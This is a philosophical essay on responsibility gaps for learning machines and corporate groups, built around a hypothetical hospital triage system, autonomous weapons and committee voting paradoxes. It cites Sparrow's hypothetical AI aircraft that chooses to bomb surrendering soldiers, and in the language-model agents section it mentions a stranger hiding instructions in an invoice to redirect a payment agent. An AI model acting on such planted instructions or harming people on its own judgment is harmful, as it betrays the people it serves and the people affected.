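# Responsibility gaps in automated and corporate decisions, and what makes an agent fit to be held responsible

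## What is a responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that somebody should be blamed for a serious harm, but the blame people deserve for it is too little in total, or none. Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 article on machines that learn. Philosophers who study companies, committees and states describe the same problem. Work on both topics relies on distinctions that people tend to blur in everyday talk about "responsibility".

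In a hypothetical case, a hospital with one scanner uses a learning system to decide which emergency patients are scanned first. The system adjusts its own scoring rule as new results arrive, and no doctor approves its rankings. One night a woman comes in with a sudden, violent headache. Her notes list blood thinners, and a competent doctor who knew both facts would have sent her to the scanner at once. The system ranks her eleventh, and she dies of a brain bleed before her turn. An inquiry finds that the developer had tested the system as thoroughly as anyone in the field knew how. The hospital's board had bought it on good evidence and reviewed its results every month. The staff on duty had followed their instructions and had no reason to doubt the rankings. Nobody could have foreseen that the latest adjustment would give patients like her a lower priority.

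### Causing, deserving blame, answering, paying

The ranking, the blood thinner and the ten patients ahead of her all helped to cause the death, but causing a harm is not enough to deserve blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on AI, gives the example of a laboratory scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths whether she stumbled because a fly got in her eye or dropped the tube on purpose as a member of a terrorist group, but she deserves blame only in the second case.

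An agent is responsible, in the sense relevant to responsibility gaps, if it is a proper target of blame or praise for what it did. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, describes responsibility as something an agent acquires by acting, which entitles other people to react, for instance by resenting the agent or demanding reasons. They need not react, and someone may be responsible for a small lapse without deserving any punishment.

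Philip Pettit distinguishes blame from the penalties people use to steer later behaviour, in a 2007 article on corporate responsibility that *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) summarises. Scolding a dog for knocking over a vase may teach it to stay away from the table, but the dog does not deserve the scolding as a guest who threw the vase would. Pettit also distinguishes deserving blame from being accountable, which means having to answer for an outcome whether or not one deserves blame for it. The parents of a teenager who breaks a neighbour's window can owe the neighbour an apology and a new pane even if they raised the child well and were asleep at the time. The hospital's chief executive is accountable to the dead woman's family in much the same way.

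A person or company is liable if the law requires them to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and some laws do this whether or not anyone was at fault. Suppose such a law applies to the hospital and the family receives all the money it could claim. The chief executive has answered and the hospital has paid, but there is still nobody to blame. Da Silva therefore treats a responsibility gap as a lack of someone who is responsible in the blame-and-praise sense, rather than a lack of legal liability.

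### Intentional agents and moral agents

Whether a harm leaves a responsibility gap depends partly on what kind of thing caused it. Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for an intentional agent. It must have states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

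The conditions don't require a biological body or feelings, so animals, robots and companies can all meet them. The hospital's system arguably meets them too. Its scores represent how ill each patient is, its goal is to limit the harm caused by waiting, and it acts by setting the order in which patients go to the scanner.

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, proposed a test that can be applied from outside, which is to treat a thing as if it had beliefs and goals and see whether that predicts its behaviour well. This works for a firm that seeks profit but not for a volcano, whose behaviour is better predicted by physics. For Dennett, passing the test is all there is to being an intentional agent. List regards passing it only as good evidence that the three conditions hold.

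A sceptic could question the hospital example. List allows that weaker systems may be advanced tools rather than agents, and a program that sorts patients by score could be one of these, like the robotic floor cleaner. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, consider the dispute over machine autonomy a distraction. They think a complicated arrangement of people and fairly simple software can give everyone involved the same excuses as a machine that learns and acts by itself.

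A moral agent can also judge its options right or wrong and act on that judgment. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) follow earlier work on free will and divide this capacity into being receptive to moral reasons in thought and being reactive to them in action. A doctor who draws up the scanner list can ask whether it is fair to keep an old man waiting behind a young one, and can change the list if it isn't. In this example, the hospital's system can do neither. It is what Himmelreich calls a "merely minimal agent", one that believes, decides and acts but cannot be responsible for what it does.

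### The definition and three test cases

Himmelreich, who found no definition of a responsibility gap in the literature that gave necessary and sufficient conditions, supplied one. In the version that List adapts from it, there is a gap whenever:

1. a merely minimal agent does something;
2. nobody else is fully responsible for it;
3. a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

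List added the word "fully" to Himmelreich's definition, which originally required that no one be responsible. Suppose the developer had been a little slow to answer an error report. Someone would then deserve a little blame for the woman's death, though far less than a doctor who had ignored her notes. This would still be a responsibility gap under List's wording, but not under Himmelreich's. List's wording fits the standard cases better. Da Silva points out that some individuals do bear part of the blame in most of these cases, and that the problem is the mismatch between the blame they bear and the blame the harm seems to warrant.

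The hospital case meets all three conditions if the hospital's system is an agent. If a hurricane had instead cut the hospital's power, and the woman had died because the scanner wouldn't run, people might still be responsible for poor preparation or a slow rescue. If they had prepared well and responded quickly, no one would be to blame for her death, but there would be no responsibility gap because no agent caused it. Himmelreich includes the agency condition to exclude events such as floods and landslides.

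Animals are a harder case for the definition. A bear might kill a camper who had stored her food properly and pitched her tent where the rangers advised. The bear has beliefs and goals of a sort, nobody else is responsible, and a human who did the same would be a murderer. This meets the definition of a responsibility gap, yet hardly anyone would feel that a culprit was missing. Himmelreich concedes in a footnote that the definition is too broad here. List also concedes this, and replies that some gaps are less worrying than others.

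The bear case is a problem for the usual account of why machines and companies differ from the weather. List says their harms have an agential source, meaning that they go back to an intentional action, while a hurricane's harms do not. But the camper's death also goes back to an intentional action. Da Silva instead argues that a gap exists only where people have a robust intuition that someone should bear responsibility, and that they have no such intuition after a storm that everyone had prepared for. This also handles the bear case, but it makes the existence of a gap depend on intuitions that may be unsound.

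The hospital case probably differs from the bear case because a doctor used to do the system's job. If the doctor ranked patients carelessly, the family could rightly blame the doctor. Now the system does the ranking, and the family has no one to rightly blame. List has a similar practical worry, that people and companies will hand risky decisions to machines and then use the machines' unpredictability as an excuse.

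Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that the third condition takes a normal adult as the standard without asking whether the comparison fits. They call this the "anthropomorphic mistake". If the system lacks moral agency, they argue, it should be compared with a young child, who lacks it too, and nobody finds it scandalous that young children escape blame. Some of the harms that philosophers describe as gaps would then be mere accidents. The objection is serious for a definition whose last condition is a comparison with an adult, but it is less decisive for the hospital. The child analogy turns attention to the adults in charge, and in the hospital they all have an excuse. Anyone who let a four-year-old decide the order of patients for a scanner would deserve blame, whereas the board, by hypothesis, deserves none for letting the system decide it.

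A responsibility gap also differs from ignorance about who is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a walker who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped the gum is responsible, but the walker will never find out who it was. Similarly, if a technician had secretly tampered with the hospital's data and left no trace, someone would be responsible, but the family could not find out who. Much the same is true when many people contributed to a harm and nobody can work out their shares, which is known as the problem of many hands. In practice, a gap and ignorance are not always easy to tell apart. Pettit sees a true shortfall of responsibility in some cases of many hands, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* includes among them the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987.

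### Four gaps in one hospital

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps with different causes, and a gap in blame is only one of them. The hospital example can illustrate all four.

Himmelreich's definition describes the culpability gap. People are culpable for a wrong if they intended it, or if they knew enough and had enough control to prevent it. In the hospital case, many parties contributed to the system, and its behaviour changed with new data. Each party has a legitimate excuse because none of them could reasonably have predicted or prevented this ranking.

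A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain to one another why they acted as they did. "Accountability" here means giving one's reasons, which is narrower than answering for an outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis because she cannot see how the software separates positive from negative cases, and its designers largely cannot either. In the hospital case, the dead woman's daughter asks the senior doctor why ten people went first, and the doctor can only reply that this was the order on the list. A patient who waited four hours and went home well would get the same reply, so this gap can open without a death or even a mistake.

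Public bodies owe explanations to a wider audience, and a public accountability gap arises when they cannot give them. Suppose the state owns the hospital, and a parliamentary committee wants to know why patients on blood thinners waited longer that month. The committee could once have questioned the doctors who used their discretion, but much of that discretion now lies with the analysts who chose the data and the contractor that wrote the software. The contractor may refuse to let anyone inspect its product. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors that could not or would not explain the failures of systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

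The active responsibility gap concerns duties that people have before anything goes wrong. It exists when those who design, run or use a system do not see that they ought to prevent it from doing harm, or see this but lack the skill or will to do it. The hospital has no such gap if everyone there took reasonable care. It would have one if the developer's engineers had thought only about shortening the average wait, or if the night manager had known that she should halt a suspicious ranking but had never learned how. But engineers who never looked for dangerous errors are good candidates for blame, unless their ignorance was excusable. So a failure of active responsibility can remove the culpability gap, and the purest culpability gaps occur where everyone behaved well.

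Da Silva doubts that the four gaps belong under one name, since fixing one may leave another unchanged. A system that printed reasons for its rankings might satisfy the daughter and the committee, but there would still be nobody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already argued that the gaps are connected and that focusing on one distorts the picture. Da Silva seems right about the definition, because lacking an explanation is a different problem from lacking someone to blame. But the gaps are still connected. A printed reason might reveal a careless step in the testing that the inquiry had missed, and the apparent culpability gap would turn out to be ordinary negligence.

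According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the culpability gap also arises in bureaucracies and companies, so learning machines did not create it. The two debates began separately, however. Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can predict or control a learning machine well enough to deserve blame for what it does, while Pettit started in 2007 from organisations whose members had each done too little wrong to account for the harm. List compared the two debates in 2021, building on earlier comparisons by Lawrence Solum in law and Migle Laukyte in philosophy. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) goes further and argues that the gap attributed to AI reduces to the problem of many hands and collective agency.

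## Why might no human be to blame for what a learning machine does?

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* starts from the rule people already use for ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what a device will do in normal use, and a manufacturer who supplies it hands over control of the device to the operator. The operator is then responsible for what happens when the device behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For a candle, the manual is just common knowledge. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle in the normal way is at fault, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

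Some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. Matthias thinks learning machines will make such cases common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
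2. She has enough control only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose what to do in light of them, so she must be able to predict what the machine will do.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does.

Matthias adds that it would be unjust to hold them responsible anyway. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he means this conclusion to cover liability too. It is less convincing for liability, because a legislature can make a company pay for a harm without proof of fault.

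### What the programmer loses

The argument that no human is to blame depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Matthias supports this claim by going through the ways of building software and asking what control the programmer loses with each.

In a conventional program, the programmer writes every statement, so any error is hers, and she can find and fix it. An expert system stores knowledge as explicit rules, for instance about the causes of motor faults, and searches them for an answer. Its programmer may not know the order of the search, but she can still read and correct each rule.

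Neural networks have no such list of rules. They consist of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and training adjusts these strengths until the network gives the right output for a set of examples. The programmer can't read what the network has learned from these strengths, so she has to give it test cases and watch the results.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts to how well they work, and it may keep doing this while in use. Matthias describes an office tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the control system should learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and unlearn it afterwards. The designer must allow errors because the system learns by trial and error. Her tests also go out of date as the system changes. Suppose a lift strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an expensive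 meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it cannot prove what the lift will do on a given morning.

Genetic algorithms imitate evolution. To find a way through a maze, the computer starts with random sequences of left and right turns, discards those that run into walls, and recombines those that do well. The designer still decides what the symbols in these sequences mean, but she loses that control in genetic programming, where the computer evolves whole programs.

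Finally, autonomous agents act where their makers can't see them, whether in a building or on the internet, so people may discover a fault long after they could have stepped in. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns that galloping saves battery power and, while galloping, runs into a small child.

These losses don't all support the claim about prediction. A programmer who cannot read a neural network may still know well how it behaves, if she has stopped its training and tested it on a million cases. A maker who is far from the machine can't intervene, but may still foresee trouble. The claim is most plausible for machines that keep learning in use, like the hospital's system.

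One of Matthias's own examples fits his argument badly. He describes software for detecting lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it lean towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse than wrongly reporting one. They knew this would frighten some healthy people. If they are blameless, it is because their choice was defensible, not because they couldn't foresee the errors.

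### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have done so because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or to frighten the soldiers watching. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when a machine does it.

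The programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle take on the risk. Sparrow excuses the programmers mainly because a system that learns from experience may act on that experience more than on its original programming. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

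The commanding officer is a better candidate for blame. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that shells can land off target, and she is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence its choice without determining it. He argues that the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame her. He concedes that the kind of freedom he has in mind must remain "somewhat mysterious".

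Sparrow also rules out holding the machine responsible, because it could not suffer in the way that punishment requires. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

The comparison shows how Sparrow differs from Matthias. Sparrow notes that a child sent to assassinate someone might be a more reliable killer than a bomb dropped from a great height, but whoever sent the child would still not control them. The officer's excuse therefore depends on another agent's decision coming between her order and the deaths, not on the weapon being especially unpredictable. Matthias also thinks society can't do without learning machines and must find new rules for them, while Sparrow thinks it would be wrong to send such weapons to war, because someone must be responsible for the deaths in a just war.

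### Can a known risk be an excuse?

The obvious objection to both arguments is that the people involved know what kind of machine they are dealing with. Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point", while his critics consider it the main one.

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road. People blame him anyway, because he could have decided not to drive. Philosophers call this tracing, since they trace the blame for something a person couldn't control back to an earlier choice he could control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extend tracing from the person who does the harm to those they call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. If a self-driving car kills someone because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are to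 blame.

Neither negligence nor recklessness requires anyone to predict the particular harm. A reckless person knows of an unreasonable risk and takes it, and a negligent person ought to have known of the risk. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge doesn't help us decide who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, that doesn't guarantee against errors. But someone who plays Russian roulette with another person's head also knows only the odds, and nobody would accept that as an excuse. The premise that control requires prediction is therefore too strong if it means predicting each act.

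Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller think its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the resulting deaths. It is negligent to give people tools they aren't competent to use, even if they are nearly competent. They contrast this with the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in Britain in 1993. Nobody had armed those boys and sent them out, so if their parents could not have foreseen the murder, no one was fully responsible for it.

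This seems to defeat Sparrow's argument in its general form. Another agent's choice doesn't excuse the person who put that agent in a position to kill, if she had good reason to expect trouble. An officer who used an autonomous weapon to avoid blame would have even less of an excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that she would be indirectly to blame because she had planned the evasion. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical risk of military AI to be this kind of evasion, in which commanders may use the systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment.

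But knowing the odds can also clear someone of blame. Simpson and Müller explain this with the idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system ought to have, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. Suppose a bridge built for vehicles of up to five tons collapses and kills people. If it collapsed because a driver took a seven-ton truck across, the driver is to blame. If it collapsed because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are to blame. But if it collapsed after rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years, and the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

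They reason in the same way about weapons, arguing that a military may use autonomous weapons if these expose non-combatants to less risk than human soldiers would, and to as little risk as the technology allows. Some machines that met this standard would still kill people who should have been safe, and no one would deserve blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness" gap. They deny that Sparrow's gap exists, but they have accepted a different responsibility gap, in the sense of responsibility that concerns blame and praise. It arises because people were justified in taking a risk, and it would arise even if those people had known the odds exactly.

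### Commanders, supervisors and control gaps

Himmelreich replies to Sparrow by examining what the commander controls. He says a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. This must hold in all relevantly similar situations. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets doesn't control whether it bombs this particular column, because in slightly different circumstances it would bomb another target or none. But she does control whether people in the region run the risk of being bombed.

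Himmelreich describes a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but he is obviously still responsible. Himmelreich argues that the commander is likewise responsible for the risk she took, though not strictly for the particular bombing.

The killer, however, meant someone to die. Himmelreich's other example is closer to the case of a careful officer. The head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. She must explain her decision and perhaps apologise, but whether she deserves blame depends on whether she was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich has shown that a commander can be answerable for what an autonomous weapon does and that a lack of control needn't excuse her, but not that there will always be someone to blame.

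Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, questions the idea that machines act alone. He accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are agents, but says they act in collaboration with people who initiate, supervise and manage what they do. As *Instrumental Robots* describes the argument, such a machine pursues its goal under the supervision of someone who can stop it or take over, so we should look to the supervisors to find out who is responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise looks for responsibility in the military chain of command.

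An army has a settled hierarchy. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies to Nyholm that several people may be involved with an automated car without obviously collaborating, so worries about gaps remain. The hospital raises a different difficulty. Its board supervised the system, reviewed the results every month and found nothing wrong. The board's role makes it the right body to question after a death, but that doesn't mean it did anything wrong.

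In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect his view with that of the philosopher Peter Strawson. Strawson argued in 1962 that our practices of holding one another responsible, through reactions such as resentment and gratitude, determine who is responsible. Most people assume instead that resentment is appropriate only toward someone who is already responsible, for instance because they had control. Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to cope with machines. They also include more than blame, since people can demand reasons from someone they don't condemn. Oimann and Tollon found no author who starts from these practices and also believes in the gap, which helps explain why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments.

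Tigard is right that victims may still have someone to turn to when nobody is to blame for a harm. But an explanation doesn't give them anyone to blame, and a practice of blaming can be mistaken. Oimann and Tollon observe that small children would not become responsible if most people began to blame them. Philosophers who start from practices usually answer that a reaction must also be fitting. That leaves the question of whether it is fitting to blame a careful developer, which is close to the question Matthias began with.

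Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that every harm done by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their 2024 article they add that the idea of a gap is contradictory. They argue that a gap would require blame to be fitting when nobody can be blamed. But if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.

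This objection works against anyone who defines a gap in that way, but not against List. List's definition requires that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible, not that blame is fitting for what the machine did. Against List, they have to rely on their other objection, that a normal adult is the wrong comparison for a machine.

They propose the term "control gaps" instead. A machine has a control gap if it has less control over its behaviour than it ought to have, and so exposes people to an unacceptable risk. The drunk driver has a control gap, but a sober and careful driver who hits someone because the sun dazzled her does not, however terrible the accident. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to prevent or close control gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, a 2025 article, similarly proposes splitting the idea of a responsibility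 gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

Looking for control gaps is useful because engineers can close them before anyone is hurt. But if the hospital's system was as safe as it should have been, it had no control gap, and there is still no one to blame for the woman's death. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call her death a blameless accident, like the one caused by the dazzled driver.

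### Adding up the blame in the hospital

List argues that a responsibility gap can arise because the people around a machine are not guaranteed to bear as much responsibility together as one person would have borne for the same act. He says people can contribute by enacting a decision, authorising it, or designing the system that makes it.

| Role | In the hospital | Blame as the case stands | What would create blame |
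|---|---|---|---|
| Enacting | The staff who followed the ranking | None: they had no reason to doubt it | A nurse sees that the ranking is dangerous and keeps quiet |
| Authorising | The board that bought and reviewed the system | None: it had good evidence and checked monthly | The board turns down a cheap way to check each adjustment |
| Designing | The developer | None: it tested as well as anyone knew how | Engineers skip tests to meet a deadline |

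As the case stands, none of these people is to blame, and a minor lapse by one of them would justify only a little blame. Blame has no unit and isn't a fixed amount to be divided among people. Two people who plan a murder together, for example, are each fully to blame. So there need not be less blame when a machine is involved, and a reckless board might deserve as much blame as a careless doctor, or more.

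Whether a remainder is left depends first on whether everyone was careful. A critic could say that no careful board would let a system change its own rule for a month between reviews when lives are at stake. Suppose the hospital sees 10,000 emergency patients a year, and that six of them used to die because doctors ranked them wrongly, but only two die from wrong rankings with the system. The board then knows that it is authorising about two deaths a year, though not whose, and it controls whether patients face that risk. If the board is blameless, it is because the alternative was six deaths. But if the hospital could easily have frozen the rule between reviews, and this would have cut the deaths to one, the board's choice was probably negligent, in which case the tracing argument would succeed.

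The result also depends on judging people by the care they took rather than by how things turned out. Some philosophers believe in moral luck, the idea that outcomes beyond a person's control can affect how much blame she deserves. They might blame a slightly careless board more heavily because a woman died. It is harder to see how bad luck alone could make a board blameworthy if it took proper care.

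Most of the remaining disagreement is about the comparison with a human that List's definition requires. A doctor who ranked the woman eleventh on the same facts would deserve a lot of blame, so comparing the machine with that doctor reveals a large gap. A critic who rejects this comparison, and compares the machine with the dazzled driver or a faulty thermometer instead, can accept every other fact about the case and deny that there is a gap.

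If all these assumptions hold, and the machine isn't responsible either, then nobody is to blame for the hospital's two deaths a year. That is still fewer than the previous six, some of which were a doctor's fault. Whether the missing blame is a loss at all is a separate question.

### Language-model agents

Matthias was mainly worried about machines that keep adjusting themselves while in use. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment system. It usually doesn't learn while in use, because the model's internal settings typically stay fixed after training until the next release. The developer can therefore test the same model that customers will use, which the lift manufacturer could not do.

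In other respects the argument fits these agents better than it fitted the lifts. What an agent does depends on the text it receives, including its user's instructions, its notes from earlier tasks, and web pages and emails written by strangers. Matthias said that programmers hand over part of their control to the machine's surroundings, and programmers of these agents hand over a great deal of it. Agents also write and run their own programs, often while nobody is watching. His rule about the operating manual fails too, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent will do in normal use. There is therefore no clear point at which control passes from the maker to the operator.

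Still, this unpredictability is a poor excuse for a firm that uses such an agent. A firm that lets an agent pay its invoices can't know which ones the agent will get wrong, but it should expect some mistakes. It can also decide how much the agent may spend, which accounts it can reach and when it must ask a person. If the firm gives the agent access to its clients' money just to save a clerk some time, and the money disappears, the firm is to blame for that decision. If a stranger hid instructions in an invoice to make the agent send the money elsewhere, the stranger is also to blame. When a model developer, a software vendor, the firm and its staff are all involved, it may be hard to work out who was careless. This is a problem of many hands, and it can arise even if several of those involved deserve blame.

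A remainder like the hospital's would arise only if all of them had taken reasonable care and the risk was worth taking. This is more plausible when the agent makes fewer serious mistakes than the people it replaces, so this kind of gap may become more common as agents get more reliable. Matthias, by contrast, expected gaps to grow because people were losing the ability to predict their machines.

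## How can a group decide something for which no member is responsible?

A harm can leave everyone with an excuse even when no machine is involved, and a simple vote is enough to show how. Suppose the hospital had a licensing committee that decided whether it could use the scanner system at all. The committee must approve a system if it is accurate enough, staff can step in when it goes wrong, and its use is lawful. Otherwise it must refuse. The three members study the same documents and come to these views:

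| | Accurate enough? | Can staff step in? | Lawful? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nurse | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee can turn these views into a decision in two ways. If it votes on each requirement and lets the decision follow, each requirement passes by two votes to one, and the committee approves a system that every member wants to refuse. If it votes directly on approval, it refuses the system unanimously but cannot give a coherent reason. Most members think the system is accurate enough, most think staff can step in, and most think it is lawful. The rules oblige the committee to approve any system that meets all three requirements, so a developer who appealed would have a good case.

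Legal scholars knew a version of this problem from courts with several judges, and called it the doctrinal paradox. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit generalises it to any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion. He points out that the ideal of deliberative democracy doesn't settle whether such a group should vote on the premises or on the conclusion. He favours voting on the premises, because a group that does so can defend its decisions with reasons.

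In his 2007 article on corporate responsibility, Pettit used a case like this to argue that a group may do wrong even though no member is to blame. Suppose the system wasn't accurate enough, and a patient dies. The radiologist had correctly judged that it wasn't accurate enough. The nurse and the lawyer had wrongly judged that it was, but they had weighed the evidence carefully and, like the radiologist, thought the committee should refuse.

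Their opposition to approval may excuse them less than it seems to. If the nurse had skimmed the accuracy report, she would deserve some blame for her mistake even though she opposed the system on other grounds. If she read it carefully, she would probably be blameless even if she had supported the system, because her care would excuse her, as it does the hospital's board. Whoever chose the voting rule may also be to blame, if that person knew it could produce approvals nobody wanted.

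### Why a better voting rule won't help

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule avoids the problem completely. They looked for a rule that turns the members' judgments into judgments of the group and meets four conditions:

1. It works whatever the members think, as long as each member has complete and consistent views.
2. It counts all members equally.
3. It settles each question by looking only at the members' answers to that question, and it treats all questions alike.
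4. It gives the group complete and consistent views.

No rule can meet all four if the group has to judge at least two independent claims and their conjunction, the claim that all of them are true. In the hospital, "approve" serves as the conjunction.

The proof is short for a committee of three. The second and third conditions imply that the committee's answer to a question can depend only on how many members say yes. If two members accept a claim, the third accepts its negation, and the committee must accept exactly one of the two. So if two yeses lead to acceptance, one yes must lead to rejection, and vice versa.

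Suppose two yeses lead to acceptance. Given the views in the table, the committee accepts all three requirements, so to be consistent it must also accept approval, which has no yeses. Zero yeses must therefore lead to acceptance too. Now suppose that only the radiologist thinks the system is accurate, and nobody accepts anything else. The committee rejects accuracy, which has one yes, but accepts approval, which has none, so it approves a system it considers inaccurate.

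Suppose instead that one yes leads to acceptance and two lead to rejection. If each member accepts a different requirement and nothing else, the committee accepts all three requirements, so again it must approve the system even though nobody voted for approval. But then, if two members accept accuracy and nobody accepts anything else, the committee rejects accuracy and still approves the system, even though accuracy is required. So neither option works.

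Real committees give up one of the conditions. Voting on the requirements breaks the third condition, because the committee never consults its members' views on approval itself. A chair who decides alone breaks the second. A committee that takes a view only when everyone agrees will often have no view, which breaks the fourth. A committee could do without the first if its members always thought alike, but then having three members would add little.

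The theorem gives some support to the idea that groups have judgments of their own. If the committee votes on the requirements, nobody can find out its view on approval by asking the members for theirs. But the members' votes on the requirements still determine everything the committee decides. A spreadsheet could apply the same rule, and nobody would say the spreadsheet has a mind. Whether a company can judge right and wrong, and so be fit for blame, depends on much more than how it counts votes.

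### Many hands and no hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding those responsible for a government's decisions. Pettit's committee seems to present a problem of "no hands", in which there is nobody to find. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, thought both writers had drawn their conclusions too quickly.

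In 2011 they introduced the term "responsibility void" for a situation in which several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, their 2018 article, set three conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome:

- She can act intentionally, plan, and tell right from wrong.
- She contributed causally, meaning that her action was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.
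- She had a reasonable alternative that would have made it less likely that she contributed.

By this test, all three members of the licensing committee are responsible for the approval. The lawyer's yes vote on accuracy was necessary for the two-vote majority on that question, and she could have voted no on everything. The same is true of her colleagues. Pettit's void appears only if voting against one's honest opinion is not a reasonable alternative, and Braham and van Hees think it is reasonable.

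That is easier to accept for a parliament than for a licensing committee. A lawyer who calls a system inaccurate when she believes the opposite has given a false report, and the hospital might discipline her for it. But a real committee member has options the model leaves out. After the vote, she can point out that nobody wants the result and ask her colleagues to reconsider, or write to the board. If she saw the problem and said nothing, she has a poor excuse.

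Voids can also arise outside committees. Two friends arrange to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or at Café Central. Each picks one at random, and they miss each other. Neither had an option that was more likely to succeed, so neither is responsible. Braham and van Hees cite a more harmful example, an account of sharecropping in India in which a similar failure to coordinate helps to keep people poor.

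The philosophers Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte worked out which voting procedures rule out voids when members may vote as they like (mentioned in Jiang and Naumov, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, 2025). A void is impossible if each requirement always counts in the same direction. In the licensing committee, a no vote can never help the system, so a member who wants to stop it knows to vote no.

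Sometimes the effect of one member's answer depends on how the others answer. Suppose the committee votes on whether a new ranking rule would produce more scans and whether the hospital needs more. It must approve the rule if the two answers match and reject it otherwise. A member who says the hospital doesn't need more scans helps to block the rule if the committee expects it to produce more, but helps to approve it if the committee expects no more. If members have no idea how their colleagues will vote, no vote is safer than any other. The committee can then approve a bad rule even though no member had a better way to prevent it.

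Duijf also argues that a responsibility void never arises when each member pursues her own aims, but can arise when the members cooperate and ask what they should do as a team. The void can then result from their uncertainty about the world or about what their teammates will do.

Even when there is a real void, the group itself may not be to blame. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives the example of an unforeseeable stampede in a town centre, where neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong, and the crowd is too loose a collection to be blamed instead. He contrasts this with the Herald of Free Enterprise ferry disaster, in which almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the ferry company was extremely sloppy, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster.

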